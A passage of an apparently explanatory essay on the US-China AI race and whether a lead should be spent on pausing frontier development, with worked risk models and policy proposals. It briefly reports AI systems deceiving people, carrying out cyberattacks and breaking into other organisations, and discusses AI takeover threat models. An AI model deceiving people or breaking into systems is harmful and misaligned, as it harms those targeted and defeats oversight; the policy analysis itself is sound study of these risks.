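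The difficulty is that some Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as self-interested. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes in the *Global Times*, thinks the calls come from companies that are finding it harder to stay ahead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, says in the same article that American companies and politicians treat AI as the key to keeping American hegemony. They have some evidence for this, since Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China when he asked the industry to slow down.

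"China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," said Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He gave this as the reason China is so committed to its own AI leadership. If Beijing agrees with him, an American attempt to build a lead that China cannot counter will make China work harder instead of persuading it to negotiate. Arbel and Tokson describe the same problem as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other.

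The suspicion goes too far in places, as when Ma says that no company will really slow down. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused training on their new models that summer after their systems broke into other organisations, and had largely restarted once they had better safeguards.

A better reply is that Beijing doesn't have to trust American motives to want limits. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that an out-of-control AI could cause chaos across China and so threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It suspects that the Party fears a reckless American laboratory more than it fears China's own companies. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published two conditions that many observers took to be the government's. The first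 was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was that the United States show that any rules bind American companies too. The United States could meet both conditions and stay ahead, but it will have trouble meeting the first if its officials describe the whole subject as a contest with China.

The talks so far are a small test of the leverage argument. They began while the United States was ahead and restricting chip sales, so neither the lead nor the controls prevented them. By November they had produced no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*. Supporters of the argument can say that a lead of six to nine months is too small to produce more. That may be true, but it also means there is no evidence yet for the larger claim.

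### The argument in Washington

American politicians use parts of these arguments, usually without separating them. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on September 13 that "whoever wins AI wins," and Superville and Tang report that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. Yudkowsky and Soares believe nearly the opposite.

Bessent has said the most. At a Breitbart News event on September 8, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. At the same event he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Bloomberg thought he was aiming this at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. His remark about pausing is an objection to pausing alone and leaves open what he would say if China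 agreed to stop. The Center for American Progress hopes Chinese cooperation might change his mind but admits it might not.

A week later Bessent came close to debating the equal-catastrophe view directly. At a hearing of the House Financial Services Committee, a lawmaker suggested that it doesn't matter who develops superintelligence first, according to etnet's Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026). Bessent answered, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This argument from values is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence to obey its owner, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say that neither side would control it.

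Sacks said "every month counts" on June 8, three months before Amodei called for a slowdown. He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States, not against a pause. The remark supports his conclusion only if regulation is what slows the United States down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap but says too much regulation isn't the reason.

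When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told him to "go ahead". According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier, so they could slow it down themselves without waiting for new rules. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. Johnson took the same position two days later. Reuters reported that he ruled out a moratorium but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

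This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts. The American lead is the distance between the best American models and the best Chinese ones, and it shrinks by the same amount whether OpenAI and Anthropic slow down by choice or by law. A voluntary slowdown does leave other American companies free to carry on, and a company can change its mind faster than Congress can repeal a statute. But if those other companies are a few months behind, part of the lead is still lost. Either Sacks and Johnson think some safety is worth losing some months of the lead, or they didn't expect the companies to accept the offer.

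## The case for spending the lead on safety

A middle view treats a lead as time that can be used for caution. A leader that is six months ahead can be cautious for six months before its rival catches up, so on this view it should slow down by that much and no more. In the worked example, this view favors the six-month pause.

The same budget covers a slowdown. A leader that works at a fraction *s* of its full speed for *D* months loses (1 − *s*) × *D* months of progress, and that loss must not be larger than its initial lead *L*:

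(1 − *s*) × *D* ≤ *L*.

With a six-month lead, the leader could work at three-quarters speed for two years.

### Amodei's three steps

People have proposed slowing AI down since 2023. Amodei thinks the early proposals made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares aligning the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

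He starts with "embedded evaluators". Each frontier company would give outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors.

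Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. They would need the government's help, including an antitrust waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody has built a way to measure that speed, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

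If China refused, the democracies could still slow down together, but only up to a limit. Amodei writes, "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have." If they slowed down by more than that lead, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, opens her reply to him with the quoted passage.

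The American lead over China is shorter than the time Amodei wants. In his second essay, in November, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That lead gives at most one extra year, and he hopes for one or two. He therefore needs either China's agreement or a larger lead, and he asks democracies to keep theirs "as large as possible". To maintain that lead, he would restrict chip sales and act against distillation, as Anthropic's policy paper also proposes.

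Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it is about a quarter of a six-month lead. But the American lead shrinks only if the best American model arrives later, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18. The delay may have weakened Anthropic's own position without changing the national lead.

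Anthropic also bars each new frontier model from helping to build later models for its first 14 days, except in safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply to every new model, so the delays would add up. If each one set progress back a full 90 days, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The actual setback is probably much smaller, since people and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

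This case assumes that a few months of safety work would make a real difference. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei has to believe that competent, moderately cautious developers can make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. If they are right, a leader that spent its whole lead on alignment would still build a system it couldn't control.

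### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sorts strategies by how much political will exists and how large a lead the leader can build. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, describes four of these strategies.

| Plan | Who is in charge | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement they can verify | Both slow down, so neither has to use up a lead |
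| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, then uses it up on alignment research done by AI |
| C | One or more companies that are somewhat worried about alignment | They gather computing power to go faster now, and hope to use the time gained on alignment later |
| D | Companies racing each other, with an unworried one in front | Nobody uses it for safety, apart from the work of a handful of employees |

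Plan B, which the group also calls "burn the lead", is the purest form of the middle view, but Marsh ranks it well below Plan A. Marsh roughly estimates that a takeover, whether by AI or by a few people using it, is about half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B.

The main reason is that Plan B has no good ending. The United States could use its superiority to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it might not have aligned. China could see either coming and escalate, perhaps to war. The two countries could also make a deal late in the race, but by then they would have more chips to hide and trust each other less. Marsh adds that in a race, leaders can more easily claim that secrecy is a strategic necessity, which helps them gather power. Even so, Marsh thinks Plan A is the least likely of the four plans and Plans C and D the most likely.

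If China rejected Plan A, a US government that was worried enough would presumably fall back on Plan B, using up its lead and sabotaging Chinese projects that didn't cooperate. Plans C and D include no response to a foreign holdout, because companies are in charge and cannot restrain one.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full version of Plan A, first reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040 Plan A* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry prepares for safe development. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that everything depends on a joint regulatory regime.

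No lead would be long enough to delay superintelligence by ten years. A leader that was a year ahead could delay it by one year by pausing alone, and the other nine would require the agreement. If China refused to join, superintelligence would arrive much closer to 2030.

The AI Futures Project also has proposals for American regulation in that case. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction, which can be the United States alone. This is a measure of absolute capability, but it covers only that jurisdiction, so the United States could pace its own companies perfectly while a holdout built the dangerous system elsewhere.

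Marsh's advice on timing conflicts with the argument that the United States should get clearly ahead before negotiating. China is learning to make its own chips, and the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, so each year of delay makes a deal harder to verify. Marsh would start now with a register of AI chips and with equipment that limits a data centre to running approved models, so that nobody can train new ones there. A government that spends two years building leverage might have more to bargain with but no longer be able to check whether the other side complies.

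A larger US lead might not make a deal more likely, either. If China were the reluctant side, a worse chance of winning might persuade it to negotiate. If China already wanted a deal, a larger lead could persuade the United States that it didn't need one. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls are good.

### Pacing at a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would tie a slowdown to the level of danger. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move staff and computing power into other work, such as making models safer, protecting society against attacks, or getting existing AI into wider use. The institute thinks this could help people who disagree about the risk compromise. Someone who doubts that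 AI will ever automate AI research should expect the rule never to apply, and so has little reason to oppose it.

The rule is a mild form of pacing. It is meant to prevent extreme acceleration, such as a large jump in capability every day, so AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Compared with today's pace, the United States might lose none of its lead, but it could still fall behind a holdout that automated its research without limit.

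Most of the institute's proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) don't depend on China's consent. Seven of them aim to extend the American lead, and another would have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without permission. The institute also rejects any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious countries. If China refused to take part, the United States would therefore prepare, monitor foreign computing power, and presumably slow down only as far as its lead allowed. Fist, Khan and colleagues still aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

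Susan Rice's proposed freeze would not use up any of the US lead, since the United States and China would both stop. But it can't begin if either country refuses, and Washington would then have to decide again how much of its lead to spend on safety. Even if China agreed, developers elsewhere, such as the institute in the United Arab Emirates, could continue.

### How far ahead is far enough?

People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they favoured that the real answer was "the larger, the better". In a December 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, she concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating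 the speed of AI.

Her explanation is psychological. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or winning. They suspect that the tests miss something, or that China has another strength that will soon let it speed up. She names six of these supposed strengths. Talent, electricity and data go into building AI. The other three concern its use: selling it, getting people to adopt models that anyone can download, and spreading it through the economy. If each of these can make a lead feel unsafe, extending the lead on an index by a few months won't reassure them.

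Americans who worry about talent point to well-known researchers who have gone back to China. Qian answers that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But the figure of 87 leaves out everyone who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek's small staff could just as well mean that a Chinese laboratory needs fewer people to stay close behind.

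Electricity is a better example for her. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power won't give China an advantage until its developers have enough chips.

Qian disputes the common assumption that state surveillance gives Chinese developers more data to train on. She argues that laboratories in China and the United States learn mostly from the same web pages, only about 1.1 percent of which are in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Developers also increasingly rely on specialised data for the later stages of training, and China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and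 would take 55 percent by late 2026.

Her argument holds even if she is wrong on some of these points, as long as none of these strengths could turn a short American slowdown into a Chinese lead. Another ChinaTalk article, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, also concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

Her prediction has some history behind it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies have used the same argument for at least eight years, about quite different technologies. They had an interest in using it, though that doesn't make it false.

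Aschenbrenner considers two years a healthy lead, and Plan B requires at least one. Neither figure commits a government to anything, which is the hardest part of Qian's objection to answer. Congress could try to answer it by setting a sufficient lead in advance. For example, once the best American model was twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one on a named index, a law could require American companies to slow down until the lead fell to six months. Officials could then no longer raise the required lead without anyone noticing.

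But a figure above the present lead, such as Aschenbrenner's two years, would still postpone restraint. Nobody would have to slow down now, and a dangerous system might arrive before the lead was large enough. And if Qian is right about the psychology, people who distrust the index would not feel safe with a twelve-month lead either. One impressive Chinese model might lead Congress to change the law.

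A law that maintained a fixed lead by requiring American companies to speed up again whenever China came within six months would also show Beijing that Washington intended to keep China permanently in second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement on those terms.

It would probably work better to decide when to slow down separately from how long to slow down. A danger threshold like the Institute for Progress's could determine when the slowdown starts, and the lead on that day could determine how long it lasts. Nobody could then postpone the slowdown by asking for a larger lead. But people could still dispute that anyone had crossed the threshold, and if the lead were three months, the slowdown might be too short to achieve much.

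Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the lead in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is in computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A developer that stops training still has its chips, so the United States could pause without giving up that advantage. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack discusses objections on both points.

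### Slowing the follower or speeding up the leader

The New Indian Express describes an unresolved tension in Amodei's request that the United States both slow down and widen its lead. Whether the two conflict depends on how the lead grows. The table compares slowing the follower by six months with speeding up the leader by six months, using the worked example.

| What changes | Leader could arrive | Follower arrives | Longest pause without falling behind | First arrival if the leader takes that pause | First arrival if it doesn't pause |
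|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Follower slows by 6 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | Month 24 | Month 12 |
| Leader speeds up by 6 months | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months | Month 18 | Month 6 |
| Leader speeds up by 6 months, and the follower gains 3 months by copying | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months | Month 15 | Month 6 |

Both methods increase the lead from six months to twelve, but only slowing the follower can delay the first dangerous system beyond month 18. If the follower copies some of the leader's extra progress, that system cannot be delayed even to month 18.

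Speeding up has one advantage, since a late pause could then give researchers twelve months with a nearly dangerous system instead of six. But if the leader failed to stop in time, the dangerous system would arrive in month 6, six months earlier than if nobody had tried to widen the lead.

The measures Amodei lists for widening the lead would all slow the follower, so he mostly avoids this problem. The Institute for Progress's seven recommendations are more mixed. Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would slow China, while more electricity and data centres could speed up American developers, unless the extra computing power were used to run existing AI. Plan C depends on speeding up, with companies gathering computing power now and hoping to be careful later. Qian notes that pushing American AI forward to widen the gap would include recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most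 wants to slow down.

Slowing the follower is also harder than speeding up the leader. China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for high-tech products such as precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that "Washington has to tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres also depend on components from China. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China somewhat weaker ones, such as Nvidia's H200. Speeding up American developers risks less retaliation and suits the companies, so a government that promised to get ahead first and slow down later would be tempted to widen its lead that way, even though doing so brings the danger closer.

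## Both views in one calculation

Someone who judges a pause by relative lead and someone who judges it by absolute capability are mostly arguing about different terms of the same sum. The version below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Write *q* for the chance that the holdout arrives first. Write *pL* for the chance of catastrophe if the leader arrives first, and *pF* for the same chance if the follower does. *VL* and *VF* stand for how good the outcome is if that side arrives first and nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe counts as zero. Then

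value = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *pL*) × *VL* + *q* × (1 − *pF*) × *VF*.

### When a pause pays

Suppose the leader and the holdout start with the same level of risk, *p*. Somebody on the leader's side values the leader's success at 1 and the holdout's at 0.5. If the leader carries on, the holdout has a 10 percent chance of arriving first. If the leader pauses alone, its researchers have time to halve its risk, but the holdout's chance of arriving first rises to 40 percent. The holdout's risk stays at *p*.

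Without a pause, the value is 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1 × 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.95(1 − *p*). With the pause, it is 0.6(1 − *p*/2) + 0.4 × 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.5*p*. The pause is better only if *p* is above one third.

| Initial risk *p* | No pause | Leader pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.9025 | 0.775 | 0.926 |
| 40 percent | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 90 percent | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

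The last column assumes that a mutual pause halves both risks and leaves the holdout's chance at 10 percent. It beats the other two columns in every row, so people who disagree about pausing alone can still both want a treaty.

With a unilateral pause, the leader still arrives first 60 percent of the time. In those cases the pause halves the risk of catastrophe, *p*, so the gain is 0.6 × *p*/2, or 0.3*p*. But the pause also makes the follower 30 percentage points more likely to win. The loss is that 0.3, times the chance that the follower's system doesn't cause a catastrophe, times the 0.5 that the leader's side loses by coming second, which comes to 0.15(1 − *p*). At 5 percent risk the gain is 0.015 and the loss is about 0.14. At 90 percent the gain is 0.27 and the loss is only 0.015, because the follower's system would avoid a catastrophe only 10 percent of the time.

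Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of one third. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, lists several in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project uses 75 percent in a worked example. The 75 percent applies to a period in which AI is already automating AI research and nobody slows down. Gan points out that such an estimate should be higher than one that includes futures where this never happens. This kind of estimate is more relevant to deciding whether to pause during that period, but it also has the least support.

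### What is losing worth?

The answer depends heavily on *VF*. If the follower's success is worth as much as the leader's, the value is 1 − *p* without a pause and 1 − 0.7*p* with one, so the pause is better whenever *p* is above zero. If the follower's success is as bad as extinction, *VF* is 0 and the pause is better only when *p* is above one half.

Someone who would hate to lose to China need not set *VF* low, because the scale starts at catastrophe and a world that a rival dominates may still be far better than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that makes this easier to see. It models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes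 everything, and *C* has no upper limit.

Rescaling their values so that catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1 makes a safe loss worth (1 − *W* + *C*)/(1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, a safe loss is worth 0.5, as in the illustration. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a safe loss is worth 0.9, even though the loser still gets nothing. Pausing unilaterally is then the better choice once *p* is above about 9 percent. So a person can care very much who wins, put the risk at only 10 percent, and still favour pausing alone.

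*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a reason to set *VF* above zero: states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. The paper's model treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which the paper lists as a limitation. It draws the opposite practical lesson, though. If defeat is survivable, a state has less to fear from a race, so breaking an agreement becomes more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low. The two lessons are consistent because a milder defeat reduces the expected loss from any action that might end in defeat, whether that action is racing or pausing alone.

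A unilateral pause looks better in Roussel and colleagues' model than in the illustration. If a leader who would win an all-out race 90 percent of the time pauses alone, the rival's chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 percent at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they plot. With a safe loss worth 0.5, the pause roughly breaks even at the 15 percent risk they assume for racing, while in the illustration it breaks even only at a risk of 33 percent. The main reason is that a state that pauses and still wins runs no risk in their model, which seems too generous. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

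### If the pause doesn't make anything safer

The illustration assumes that the pause halves the leader's risk. If the pause instead cuts the risk by a quarter, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50 percent. If it cuts the risk by a tenth, *p* has to be above 71 percent.

If the pause doesn't reduce the leader's risk, only the delay itself could count in its favor, and the formula leaves delay out. With *VF* at 1 the pause makes no difference to the total, and with *VF* at 0.5 it lowers the value from 0.95(1 − *p*) to 0.8(1 − *p*). The case for a unilateral pause is strongest in the bottom row of the table, where doom is nearly certain, but only because the pause there cuts the leader's risk from 90 to 45 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think alignment may need decades of work, can't assume that a pause of several months would do that.

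They can still defend the pause because it lets everybody live a little longer. At 90 percent risk, the extra chance of losing lowers the expected value by 0.015, so the pause is worthwhile if the delay is worth more than 1.5 percent of a successful outcome. At 5 percent risk, the delay would have to be worth about 14 percent of one, which makes this defense harder for a person who expects success.

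### How fast a follower catches up

The formula takes *q* and the leader's risk as separate inputs, but both depend on how long the pause lasts, what the leader does with it, and how fast the follower moves in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models these together.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to complete it, with half its computing power going to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months.

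Danger builds up along the way instead of appearing at one threshold. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains the two kinds, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which might behave in ways nobody has seen before, and it adds up with every gain in capability, however slowly the gain comes. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. A slowdown leaves the total step hazard where it was and adds months of state hazard. Delay on its own can therefore make things worse, and what rescues it is safety knowledge, *S*, which shrinks both:

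monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

If the hazard over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets *H* to 1.39 for a leader at full speed, which gives a probability of 75 percent. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the second half of the climb.

The follower starts six months behind and makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by diffusion:

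follower's speed = *a* + *d* × *G*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month. In the full model *a* grows over time, but the catch-up formula is easiest to derive if it stays constant.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. Every unit by which it shrinks takes *d* off that speed, because there is less left to copy. A quantity that falls at a constant proportional rate decays exponentially, so after *t* months the follower's speed is (*a* + *dG*₀)e^(−*dt*). It draws level when the gap is zero, and at that moment only its own research is left, so its speed is *a*. Setting the two equal gives e^(*dT*) = 1 + *dG*₀/*a*, and therefore

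*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*, where *u* = *dG*₀/*a*.

Here *T* is the catch-up time, and *u* is how much of the follower's progress came from diffusion at the moment of the halt, relative to its own research. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its calendar lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀). Dividing one by the other shows how much longer the catch-up takes than the lag suggests:

*T*/lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

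With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, as in the basic version of the worked example, where a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and the same follower needs 12 months. It closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, while there is still plenty to copy, and the rest in the next six.

The 12 months is an input to Gan's model. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated in August 2026 that the United States was four to eight months ahead in capability and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan works backwards from those estimates to the amount of diffusion they would require. With a six-month lag and constant speeds, about 80 percent of the follower's progress would have to come from the leader. A four-month lag would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent. In the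 full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure for a six-month lag is 81 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly.

When a follower depends this heavily on the leader, the leader can slow down without losing its lead. The budget rule assumed that the follower keeps its speed, so under that rule a leader that slows down eventually uses up its lead. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which at equal capability runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could match that speed with about 0.9 percent of its computing power, compared with the 50 percent it normally uses for capability research. But it would then be barely ahead and have almost no time to react if anything changed.

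In this model, a leader that is overtaken can still finish first. If the leader stops for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12 and then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with 64 times the computing power it had when it stopped, runs through the whole takeoff period in less than four months, and finishes first. Whether it matters that the follower was ahead for two years depends on what a state can do with a temporary lead. The speed of the restart is also alarming. The AI Futures Project calls computing power that builds up during a pause "dry tinder", because it could feed a very fast takeoff once the pause ends.

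### Does the first arrival end the danger?

The formula at the start of this section counts only whoever builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues make the same simplification and list it as a limitation, because a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. Gan calculates the risk both with and without this simplification.

Under "first-arrival closure", all danger ends when either side completes the takeoff period. The winner might use its AI to protect everybody from the other side's AI. Under "independent closure", each side's danger continues until that side completes its own takeoff period. Gan uses first-arrival closure as the baseline but describes it as an assumption, not a result.

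| Policy | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends all danger | Catastrophe if each side's danger runs to its own arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month leader pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month leader pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader does just enough capability research to stay ahead, with 25% of computing power on safety | 67% | 67% |
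| 24-month mutual pause with safety research | 7% | 79% |

These are probabilities of a catastrophe anywhere, whichever side causes it. If the first arrival ends all danger, what the leader does with a pause matters more than the pause itself. A one-year pause lowers the risk from 80 to 71 percent if the leader uses the freed computing power to serve customers, and to 29 percent if it uses that power for safety. A 12-month mutual pause gives 27 percent, so it matters little whether the follower joins for that year. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer without either side falling behind. The 7 percent figure for a two-year mutual pause assumes that both sides comply throughout, and much of Gan's paper is about whether they would.

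If each side's danger lasts until its own arrival, the same leader pause achieves almost nothing. The leader is safer, but the follower still has to go through its own takeoff, and Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's ordinary rate. The best policy available to the leader alone is now to crawl forward just ahead of the follower, which gives 67 percent, far better than stopping for a year and restarting. The crawl stretches the takeoff to about 47 months, so the follower has much longer to build up safety knowledge. The follower also catches up just as the leader finishes, so hardly any danger remains afterwards. Under first-arrival closure, however, the crawl is more than twice as risky as the pause.

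Better safety work by the follower reduces the risk much more when the leader pauses than in a full-speed race. If the follower accumulated safety knowledge at the leader's ordinary rate, the leader pause would leave a risk of 62 percent instead of 94. If it kept its own slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. In a full-speed race, either change only lowers the risk from 99 percent to 94. A leader who expects the danger to continue after its own arrival therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all of that research.

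A rule that lowers the leader's own risk can still raise the global risk. Gan tests two other rules from the same set of proposals. One caps the monthly risk a company may run, and the other requires companies to do AI research with models that are several months old. For the leader alone, the cap lowers risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the model rule lowers it to 68 percent. When a follower is also racing, the global risk under first-arrival closure rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the cap and to 87 percent under the model rule. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up at that same dangerous level.

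In Gan's baseline, a unilateral pause does best at the very start of the takeoff. This is awkward for anyone who wants to save the lead for a late pause, such as the AI Futures Project, which cares most about slowing down late. But Gan's model begins roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, and the AI Futures Project's staff have median dates for that between 2027 and 2030. A leader who saved its lead until then would still be pausing later than one who stopped now. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the best moment for the pause moves to about month 15.

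### Closure does not divide the two camps

The split between people who want to keep the lead and people who want a pause doesn't match the split between first-arrival closure and independent closure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence will kill everyone, so, like believers in first-arrival closure, they think nothing after the first arrival matters. But they reject Gan's version, in which the winner makes everybody safe. Anthropic wants a commanding American lead, but it also says the competition has no finish line, which fits better with danger that continues after the leader arrives. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pathogens also expects the danger to continue, and may want a pause, a lead or both.

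First-arrival closure also does not favour racing. Although it makes the first finisher all-important, a leader's pause helps most under this assumption. The leader in Gan's model can stop for a year and still finish first, so it gets the safety benefit without losing more races. But in the illustration, the pause raised the follower's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The results differ because of how much each calculation assumes about catch-up. Gan's leader knows that the follower needs exactly 12 months to catch up. A real government would be guessing, and a pause planned for 12 months could be too long.

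The table also leaves out value judgments. A catastrophe counts the same whoever causes it, and a safe finish counts the same whoever achieves it, which amounts to setting *VL* and *VF* both to 1. Two people could accept every percentage in the table and still disagree about a longer pause that might let the follower finish first, because one would set *VF* at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. If they settled the closure question, they would know how much danger remains after the first arrival, but they would still have to argue about what kind of world a safe finish would leave.

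### How much weight the numbers can bear

One economist, Gan, produced the calculation, using Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all of it. The inputs are a larger problem. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk come from the AI Futures Project, which says it is "highly uncertain" about both and offers them "for the sake of example". Gan simply assumes other numbers, including the follower's slower safety work and the split between state and step hazard. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months raises the risk that remains after the best unilateral pause from 29 to 49 percent, and after a two-year mutual pause from 7 to 26 percent. Gan describes the results as a scenario.

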